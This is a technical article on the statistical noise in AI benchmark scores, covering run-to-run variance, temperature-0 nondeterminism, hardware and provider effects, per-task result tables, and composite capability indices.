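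How much repeated runs help depends on how solve rates vary across tasks. Repetition gains nothing if a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, because every run gives the same result. If the model instead has a 50% chance on every task, all the variance comes from the attempts. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that evaluators report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks, or Var(x)/(Var(x) + E[σ²]) in Miller's notation. It is 1/3 in Miller's example. A value near 1 means that repeated attempts at the same task nearly always have the same outcome.

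A common mistake is to treat repeated attempts as extra tasks. In Miller's example, ten attempts at each of 30 tasks produce 300 answers. The ordinary formula for 300 independent answers gives a standard error of 2.9 points, but the correct figure is 5.8. One attempt at each of 300 different tasks could reach 2.9 points. For the same total number of attempts, adding tasks gives a more precise estimate than repeating them, but good new tasks are much harder to obtain than new attempts.

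### Ten runs on SWE-bench Verified

The most detailed measurements come from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open models in two harnesses, with each model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers recommend. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows five of the configurations.

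| Model and harness | Temperature | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 1.4 points | 21.4% and 26.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 1.8 | 19.8% and 25.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 1.0 | 28.8% and 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 1.0 | 18.2% and 21.4% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 1.1 | 61.8% and 65.0% |

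In each of the 12 configurations, the highest of ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points above the lowest. Two randomly chosen runs would differ by less, about 1.7 points on average, based on the median standard deviation of 1.5 points. Changing the harness made a much larger difference for Devstral-2, which scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, which averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about half the variance of a single-run score came from variation between attempts. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the share was about a quarter. These shares are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Although total scores were fairly stable, the outcomes on many individual tasks changed between attempts. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

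From these results, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison needs. If both models have a standard deviation of σ between runs and the true gap is δ, the number of runs for each model is

K = 2 × 7.85 × σ² / δ²

where 7.85 is the factor from Miller's formula for the number of tasks. With σ at 1.5 points, a 2-point gap takes 9 runs per model, a 1-point gap takes 36, and a 5-point gap takes 2. A single run can be enough for a 10-point gap.

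None of the three models was at the frontier, and none scored above about 64%. A model that solves nearly every task has less room to vary, so its scores should differ by fewer points between runs. But when the leading models all score that high, the gaps between them are smaller too.

### How often the better model loses

Another way to express the variation is as the chance that the better of two models scores higher. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this chance is

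P = Φ(δ√K / (σ√2))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. When the true gap equals one standard deviation between runs, the better model wins 76% of comparisons based on one run each. With four runs each it wins 92%, and with nine it wins 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, a model that is truly 1.5 points better would therefore lose about one single-run comparison in four.

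*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) measured how often one model or reasoning strategy outscores another when each is run once. A reasoning strategy is a procedure built around a model, such as voting over several answers or searching through a tree of partial solutions. The paper tested 12 models, plus 10 strategies that all used the small model GPT-4.1 Nano, and ran each model and each strategy 30 times on each of six benchmarks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of comparisons between single runs. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models whose results the paper shows, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%.

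The same study divides up the variance of individual results and attributes only about 1% to repetition. That 1% covers only shifts that affect a whole run, such as a run in which the model does worse on every task, so it need not conflict with the win rates. Chance variation in individual attempts is part of the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance. Runs seem to differ mainly because many separate attempts succeed or fail by chance, as Miller's formula assumes.

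Potatmitis and colleagues also looked for ways to make results more stable. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the scores but didn't reduce the variation. Higher reasoning effort, tested on three models with ten runs per setting, used more tokens without reliably improving scores or stability. This doesn't contradict the large gains from compute on benchmarks like FrontierMath, where the budgets were much larger and the problems harder. Some strategies use a model to judge partial solutions during the search. Replacing that model with a perfect judge did reduce the variation on a number puzzle, and it also improved the results.

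### Small models and 30 problems

Much of the current concern about score variation between runs goes back to *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Researchers were then publishing many new training methods for small reasoning models, often with AIME scores as evidence. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine such models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices.

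"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" reports that a model's score on the 2024 AIME varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation. If attempts at the 30 problems are independent, the expected standard deviation is largest when the model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, and even then it is only √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's table of ten-run results, most standard deviations on this test are between 3 and 7 points, or about one or two problems.

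Variation this large was enough to make a training method look effective. OpenRS, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics benchmarks, but over ten runs on the 2024 AIME, one of its models averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. The gain from another method, DeepScaleR, remained over repeated runs, with an average of 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. Robert and Qader's *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a 2026 review of newer training methods, still warns that a three-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

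*A Sober Look* has weaker evidence that hardware and software affect scores. One model's average on the 2024 AIME differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, and a larger model's by up to 6. But if each average covered ten runs, the study's usual number for AIME, and single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 4.4 points between the highest and lowest of five identical clusters. Chance could therefore account for much of the difference. The paper also compared two programs for running the test, with three runs each. One model scored 26.6% in both, while another scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. That 4.5-point gap is a little over one problem and could also be chance.

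### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

Rounding differences on the server can change a model's answers even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City.

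A difference like this can change an agent's result. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens in two runs at temperature 0 on a task in the Django web framework. It then planned to search for a particular piece of code in one run, and to check the source code more generally in the other. The narrower search led to a patch in the wrong place and the attempt failed, while the broader search led to the right place and the attempt succeeded. In nano-agent, temperature 0 delayed the first difference between DeepSWE-preview's runs from a median of 5 tokens to 56, which is still very early in an attempt. The standard deviation between runs didn't fall for any of the models.

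In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of hardware at temperature 0 by running four small models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With numbers stored in a common 16-bit format, the score of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 9.2 points on the 2024 AIME, about as much as the percentage of heads varies in sets of 30 coin tosses. With much more precise 32-bit numbers, the score didn't change.

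The reasoning models' scores varied more than those of ordinary models, whose standard deviations on AIME were below 2 points. Yuan and colleagues point out that a long chain of reasoning has more places where runs can diverge, and that the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, their probabilities were 46.65% and 46.64%. However, the ordinary models also solve few AIME problems, so fewer of their results can change. On MATH-500, which has 500 easier problems, the standard deviations were 1.0 and 1.6 points for the reasoning models and 0.8 and 0.9 for the ordinary ones.

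Evaluators who control their own servers can eliminate the variation. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that the batch size no longer affected it, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds. Evaluators who use a commercial API usually can't make such changes.

Even if temperature 0 makes a model's answers perfectly repeatable, a single run can be no more precise than before, and averaging repeated runs no longer helps. Miller illustrates this with a true-or-false test on which the model's solve rates at the normal temperature are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and never does if it used to do so 40% of the time. The variance between attempts disappears, but the variance between questions triples,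 from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance stays the same.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average score. If the solve rates in Miller's example range from one third to 100%, the mean score rises from 67% to 75%. DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent fell instead, from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature merely to reduce noise. Doing so may make the score more repeatable but less representative of the model as people use it.

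### Machine configuration

The score of an agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic discovered this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard and machine errors ended as many as 6% of its attempts. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped an attempt as soon as it exceeded these amounts, while the official leaderboard's system allowed brief excesses.

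In an experiment published in February 2026, Anthropic ran one Claude model in six configurations, from strict limits to none, with the same harness and tasks throughout. The score rose by 6 points from the strictest configuration to the unlimited one, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The intermediate results show that fewer machine errors do not explain nearly all of this gain, even though the share of attempts that ended in one fell by a similar amount, from 5.8% to 0.5%.

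| Change in limits | Change in machine errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| from the recommended amounts to three times as much | −3.7 points | within chance variation (p = 0.40) |
| from three times as much to no limit | −1.6 points | almost +4 points |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amounts mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by more than twice as much as the error rate fell. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would still have come from attempts that had previously run to the end and failed. The extra memory let the model use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software packages or running demanding tests.

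Generous memory limits favour some AI models. One task requires fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A ranking of these models could therefore depend on how much memory the machine has.

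Extra memory makes less difference on less demanding tasks. Anthropic tested 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, and five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because the API was slower at busy times, but it didn't measure this.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed amount of resources for each attempt and a higher limit at which the attempt stops. The two levels should be close enough that scores differ between them only by chance. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points unless they know the configurations match. That threshold is lenient for a benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, because the choice of tasks alone creates more than 3 points of uncertainty.

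Terminal-Bench has since revised 28 tasks in version 2.1, and some of the largest gains came where the allotted resources had not matched the task (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Version 4.0 uses Anthropic's method to set time, memory and processing limits, and Terminal-Bench reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the output limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still reached the time limit on some attempts. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

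### Model providers and prompts

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tested five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting providers, with four runs per provider. Requests that still failed after three retries counted as wrong answers. Scores differed between providers for every model.

Many of the differences had nothing to do with reasoning. Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or incomplete answers, or applied a lower token limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, so Epoch AI excluded providers that didn't allow that many. Another fault was the ignored effort setting mentioned earlier. Providers also had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with older models such as Qwen3, which matters because a new model's first scores attract the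 most attention.

Epoch AI's strict scoring makes these faults visible but exaggerates their effect on published results, because Epoch normally clears such errors before publishing. An evaluator can detect most of these faults by counting failed requests and unfinished answers. However, an ignored effort setting produces no error message, so an evaluator can detect it only by comparing several settings.

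Prompts had less effect. Scores ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature, a difference of about 12 questions, but they varied by about as much when it changed nothing. A real difference of two or three points between prompts could still easily go unnoticed in so much noise. Epoch notes that the prompt made more difference for older models and can still have a large effect when a model works as an agent.

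### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Many papers report a score with a margin calculated from repeated runs, such as 52.3 ± 6.3. This margin measures how much the score would vary if the evaluator ran the same tasks again. It leaves out the variance that comes from the choice of tasks, so it can become misleadingly small as the number of runs grows.

For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from run-to-run variation from 1.5 points to about 0.5. But when the score is used to estimate performance on similar tasks in general, its standard error falls only from about 2.1 points to 1.6, and further runs would barely reduce it. The nine runs that Bjarnason and colleagues recommend for detecting a 2-point gap therefore apply only to a gap on these particular 500 tasks. Even with unlimited runs, a 500-task benchmark could reliably detect only a general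 gap of about 4 points, under Miller's assumption about how much two models' solve rates differ between tasks (ω² = 1/9).

A model's score can change substantially with a new set of problems. *A Sober Look* reports that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 52.3% over ten runs on the 2024 AIME problems and 39.0% over ten runs on the 2025 problems. The standard deviation between runs was about 6 points, so each average has a standard error of about 2 points, far too little to explain a 13-point drop. The 2025 problems may have been harder, or the model may have seen some of the 2024 problems in training. Even if neither is true, scores on two sets of 30 problems with evenly spread solve rates would typically differ by about 7.5 points, however many times the evaluator ran each problem.

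## What does a task-by-task table show that an average hides?

A per-task table has a row for each task and a column for each model or run, and it shows which attempts succeeded. Two models, or two runs of one model, can have the same average but succeed on different tasks. An average doesn't show whether a second attempt would help, whether the model will succeed again on a task it has solved once, or which of two models suits a particular job.

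### Two models that both score 60%

Suppose two models attempt the same ten tasks five times each. Model A always solves six tasks and never solves the other four. Model B has a 0.6 probability of solving each task on each attempt. The table shows A's results, which are the same in every run, and one possible set of results for B, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Task | A, every run | B, run 1 | B, run 2 | B, run 3 | B, run 4 | B, run 5 | B's successes |
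|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | 60% | 40% | 70% | 60% | 80% | 50% | 30 of 50 |

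Each column gives the result of one run. A scores 60% every time, while B's scores range from 40% to 80%. The standard deviation of B's single-run score is √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15 points. An evaluator who ran each model once would find B ahead 38% of the time, A ahead 37%, and the two tied otherwise.

Each row shows how dependable a model is on one task. A's rows contain only successes or only failures, so further attempts would change nothing, while nearly all of B's rows contain both. B solved task 5 every time and task 7 only once, but its true solve rate is 60% on both, so the difference is due to chance.

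| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 (expected score with one attempt) | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 (solved at least once in five attempts) | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% |
| pass^5 (solved in all five attempts) | 60% | 0.6⁵ = 8% |

B is the better choice for a programmer whose software tests can pick out a correct attempt. A is better where every failure is serious, if the user knows which six tasks it can do. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is zero for A and 91 points for B, and real models fall in between.

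On multiple-choice tests, pass@k is a poor guide to what a model can do, because each extra attempt is another chance to guess correctly. With four options per question, random guessing has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

### Equal scores from different tasks

*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can operate the parts of a web page, such as sliders and date pickers. In the hardest condition, the agent sees only a screenshot and has to click or drag at exact coordinates. GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice in this condition, with the same code and model service. It scored 52.5% both times, but the outcome changed on 17.3% of the tasks.

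| | Solved in run 2 | Failed in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in run 1 | 122 | 24 |
| Failed in run 1 | 24 | 108 |

The exactly even split was partly luck. If each of the 48 changes was equally likely to go either way, they would balance exactly only about 11% of the time. A large imbalance would also be unlikely, since the two totals would typically differ by about 7 tasks (√48), or 2.5 points. Averages are much more stable than individual rows because most of the changes cancel out.

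Guan and colleagues ran eight combinations of model and interface twice each. Each combination's two scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but 2.5% to 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between runs. These changes were most common on harder tasks and tasks that involve dragging.

Some tests have even more unstable rows. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) has 200 multiple-choice questions that models can answer by running a geochemistry simulator. GPT-5.1 attempted all 200 four times with the simulator, and got 118 of them (59%) right on some attempts and wrong on others. The table's last column shows how many questions to expect if the model's solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

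| Correct answers in four attempts | Questions | Expected with evenly spread solve rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 40 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 42 | 40 |

The match is close, so the even spread that Miller assumed in his examples is realistic for this model and test. The close match also shows a problem with how Zhang and colleagues read their results. They treat the 82 questions with a constant outcome as deterministic, meaning the model would always get them right or always get them wrong. But evenly spread solve rates would produce about 80 such questions even if the model had some chance of getting each question right and some chance of getting it wrong. For example, the model would fail a question with a 30% solve rate four times in a row 24% of the time.

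The share of tasks whose result changes between runs also depends on the number of runs. If solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a third of tasks would change in two runs, three fifths in four and two thirds in five. The 59% for GPT-5.1 is therefore not comparable with the 17.3% for GPT-5 mini. On average, two of GPT-5.1's four runs differed on about 32% of the questions, which is still nearly twice the figure for GPT-5 mini.

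When a model fails most tasks on every run, few tasks can change outcome between runs, even if the model is inconsistent on the ones it can solve. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 long tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. The other 12 are 14% of the 87 tasks but half of those the model ever passed. Similarly, only four of 48 problems changed outcome between GPT-5 Pro's two runs on FrontierMath Tier 4, but those four were half of the eight it solved at least once.

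| Model and benchmark | Tasks | Runs | Average score | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, ComponentBench | 278 | 2 | 52.5% | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1, PHREEQC-MCQ-200 | 200 | 4 | 50% | 80% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 87 | 5 | 19% | 28% | 14% |
| GPT-5 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 48 | 2 | 13% | 17% | 8% |

Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no other model had ever solved, and it did so in both runs. A lucky guess is a much less likely explanation for two successes than for one.

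Newer and stronger models also get different results on the same task from one run to the next. Sediqin and colleagues examined public leaderboard results for five models on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five attempts per task. Depending on the model, 27% to 42% of the tasks had both passes and failures. The table compares how many tasks each model passed on its earliest attempt with how many it passed on every attempt, excluding attempts that failed for technical reasons.

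| Model | Passed on the earliest attempt | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 (71%) | 34 (52%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 (65%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 (56%) | 26 (39%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 (52%) | 22 (33%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 (29%) | 8 (12%) |

Claude Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6.1 Sol by six tasks in the middle column and trails it by four in the last. Neither gap is large enough to show that one model is better. Each model also ran with the settings from its own leaderboard entry, so the harness may account for some of the differences. But a reader who cares about consistency has no reason to prefer Fable 5.1, despite its higher score on the first attempt.

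The amount of instability is itself hard to measure. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five more times on 50 of the 87 professional tasks. In the original runs, 25% of the tasks had moved between pass, partial credit and fail, compared with 46% in the new runs. They chose the 50 tasks partly by difficulty and earlier result, which may account for some of the increase, but they don't have a full explanation.

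### Comparing the rows of two models

Two models with similar averages may be good at different things. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 programming tasks, with five runs each and partial-credit grading. The scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six. Across all tasks, the correlation between their scores was only 0.42.

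With only five runs per task, random variation in each model's scores lowers that correlation, so the correlation between the models' true strengths is probably higher than 0.42. To estimate how much higher, an evaluator could run one of the models another five times on each task and correlate its two sets of scores. If that correlation were 0.9, the two models would clearly have different strengths, but if it were 0.5, most of the disagreement between them could be noise.

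When models solve few tasks, a small overlap between the tasks they solve can also look more meaningful than it is. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six frontier models on 85 visual puzzles, five from each of 17 types, and reports that no puzzle was solved by all six. But Claude Fable 5 solved only three, so the six models could have had at most three solved puzzles in common. GPT-5.5, the best of the six, solved nine. The people who took the test averaged 96%.

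Per-task tables can also show where a new tool or setting helps a model and where it hurts. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's answers with and without the geochemistry simulator. All five models in the table scored higher with the simulator, but each also got some questions wrong that it had answered correctly without it.

| Model | Right without simulator | Still right with it | Lost | Gained | Share kept | Score with simulator |
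|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 64 | 10 | 104 | 86.5% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84 | 70 | 14 | 97 | 83.3% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 35 | 19 | 110 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 31 | 24 | 77 | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78 | 46 | 32 | 62 | 59.0% | 54.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the simulator made the weaker models fail questions they were able to answer. Guessing is a simpler explanation for many of the losses. Without the simulator, these models scored between 27% and 42%, and random guessing would give 25%. If most of their correct answers were guesses, a model using the simulator would do about as well on those questions as on any others. The last two columns of the table are close for four of the five models, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on the questions it had already got right.

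GPT-5.2's answers also suggest guessing. Without the simulator, it chose option B on 101 of the 200 questions, although B was correct on only 47. Of the 24 questions it got right without the simulator but later got wrong, B was the correct answer to 14. It had probably got many of these right only because it chose B so often.

A table can also compare different wordings of the same question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model rephrase questions from four benchmarks, checked that the meaning stayed the same, and tested 13 mostly small or older models. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings.

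That figure overstates how often right answers became wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 answered 9.1% correctly in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote over all wordings. So at most 15.9% of the questions can have changed between right and not right, yet Faghih and colleagues report a change for 21.8%. The other changes must have been between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer. Some changes may also be unrelated to wording, because a model can answer the same question differently even at temperature 0.

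### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that the older one could not, or because it solves the same tasks more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues separate these possibilities with three measures:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts. The researchers require two successes to exclude lucky ones.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on the tasks within the model's reach.
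- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve those tasks.

Apart from tasks solved exactly once, a model's average score is its reach multiplied by its reliability. Suppose an older model has a reach of 60% and a reliability of 70%, for a score of 42%, and a newer model scores 56%. The newer model may have a reach of 80% with the same reliability, which means it can do new kinds of work. Or it may have the same reach and a reliability of 93%, so it needs less supervision on work the older model could already do.

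The researchers estimated how each measure changed with newer models, adjusting for each task's difficulty. The table shows which changes were statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking challenges | higher, mainly on harder tasks | higher, mainly on harder tasks | fewer tokens |
| FrontierMath | higher, mainly on harder tasks | higher, mainly on harder tasks | no clear change |
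| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | higher, mainly on harder tasks | higher | fewer tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | higher | higher | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | higher | higher | fewer tokens |
| HealthBench Hard | higher | no clear change | fewer tokens |

Reach rose on all six benchmarks. The estimated gains were largest on FrontierMath and the hacking challenges and smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, although the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Reliability rose on five, even though a newer model's reach includes harder tasks, which it tends to solve less consistently. Adding those tasks would lower its average reliability if nothing else changed.

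Reach and reliability overlap, however. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has a 26% chance of succeeding at least twice in five attempts, and a model that solves it 50% of the time has an 81% chance. If a newer model raises the solve rate from 20% to 50%, the task will often count as newly reached, although the older model could already solve it sometimes. Five attempts are too few to distinguish a task that a model never solves from one that it solves occasionally.

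AISI states that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An upgrade that raises the average score could therefore worsen results for people who use a model for one kind of work.

AISI has not yet published the analysis behind this figure or explained how much lower a result must be to count as worse. Chance alone could produce many apparent losses. If two equally good models each made five attempts per task, and their solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, the newer model would succeed less often than the older one on about 32% of tasks. That share would be much smaller on benchmarks where both models nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Until AISI publishes the details, the 10% to 30% is best treated as an upper estimate of how often newer models are really worse.

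### Averages over several benchmarks

Composite indices average scores from several benchmarks, which hides even more detail. The result depends on how much weight each benchmark gets. For example, if model X scores 90% on a coding benchmark and 40% on a science benchmark, while model Y scores 70% and 58%, X leads 65% to 64% when the two benchmarks are weighted equally. If the science benchmark gets 60% of the weight, Y leads 62.8% to 60%.

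| Weight of coding and science | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 65% | 64% |
| 40% and 60% | 60% | 62.8% |

The ranking reverses when coding counts for less than about 47% of the average. No weighting is correct for everyone, because a programmer and a chemist need different things. Even with equal weights, benchmarks with more widely spread scores have more influence on the ranking. If every model scores between 90% and 95% on one benchmark and between 20% and 70% on another, the second will largely determine the order.

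How a benchmark handles missing results can affect its ranking more than the weights in its composite score. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested four inexpensive models on ten psychology experiments in a web browser, with ten sessions per model and experiment. Its composite score gives 15% of the weight to finishing the experiment, 35% to accuracy and 50% to whether the responses show patterns typical of people. Three other sets of weights left the ranking unchanged. But many sessions ended too early to measure the human-typical patterns, and leaving these sessions out swapped the last two models.

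| Model | Average over all sessions | Average over measurable sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 26.4 | 48.3 |

Qwen's low overall average comes mostly from experiments it didn't finish. Only 41 of its 100 sessions were measurable, and in those it did about as well as Kimi and GPT-5.4 nano. The first column is more useful for choosing an agent to complete tasks unaided, and the second for studying how the models respond during the experiments.

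Simple averages also require every model to have taken every benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, on one common scale. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope (α) of 3, a model with a capability of 2.5 should score 82%, and one with a capability of 1.5 should score 18%. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can still be compared through other models that have been tested on both of their benchmarks.

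Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so more than 80% of the possible combinations were missing. The method can track progress over many years because harder benchmarks still measure differences between models that have reached the top of the easier ones. The resulting capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which the researchers hadn't used to calculate them. Scores on GPQA-Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for individual benchmarks was 62%.

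A single index is convenient, but it hides differences in what models are good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google more on images.

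The method also carries over problems from its input scores. Many of these scores come from outside sources that tested different models in different harnesses, so a model may seem more capable because its evaluator used a better setup. The inputs are averages, so two models that solve entirely different tasks on a benchmark look the same if their scores match. The published error bars show how far a capability can move before the fit becomes 5% worse. They are not confidence intervals, so they don't show how much the estimate would change with other tasks or repeated runs.

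These problems matter most when two models have similar scores. GPT-5 had an estimated capability of 2.65 and OpenAI's o3 had 2.51, a gap equal to about three months of progress at the rate the researchers measured. The index is better suited to tracking long-term trends than to choosing between two current models. A table of results on tasks similar to the intended work is more useful for that choice.

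### Noisy cells, false patterns and leaked tasks

A single cell of a per-task table gives very little information about a model's solve rate. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the 95% Wilson interval for its solve rate still extends to 43%. With one success in five, the interval runs from 4% to 62%.

Even ten attempts may not be enough to measure a model reliably on a single task. In 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with an experiment in *CogArena*, the model showed none of the typical human patterns in some sessions and at least a trace in others. Kimi K2.5 averaged 63.2 points on an experiment about risky choices, with a standard deviation of 24.8 between sessions. Fernandez and colleagues therefore draw conclusions from the whole set of experiments and don't rank models on individual ones. Gemini 3 Flash's overall lead was much more stable, as it ranked first in all 2,000 random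 resamplings of the sessions.

In a table with many rows, some will also show large gaps by chance. The 200 geochemistry questions come from 21 scenarios. With the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall score, but in one scenario Opus answered all ten questions correctly and Sonnet only four. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.031 for six disagreements that all favour the same model. That would be significant if an evaluator had chosen this scenario in advance. With 21 scenarios, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/21, or about 0.002, so the gap is not significant and is only a reason to test the two models on more questions of that type.

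The same correction makes it very hard to prove that a newer model has become worse at a particular task. If the older model succeeds in all five attempts and the newer one in none, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.008. With 100 tasks, the corrected threshold is 0.0005, so even this result, the most extreme possible with five attempts per model, isn't significant. Each model would need at least eight attempts, even if one succeeded every time and the other never did.

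A safer method is to use one set of runs to find suspicious rows and a new set to test them, because the runs that drew attention to a row usually give results that are too extreme. Sediqin and colleagues found that when a model repeated tasks, its scores tended to fall on those it had originally passed and rise on those it had failed. Chance alone would produce this pattern, and the average over all tasks hardly changed.

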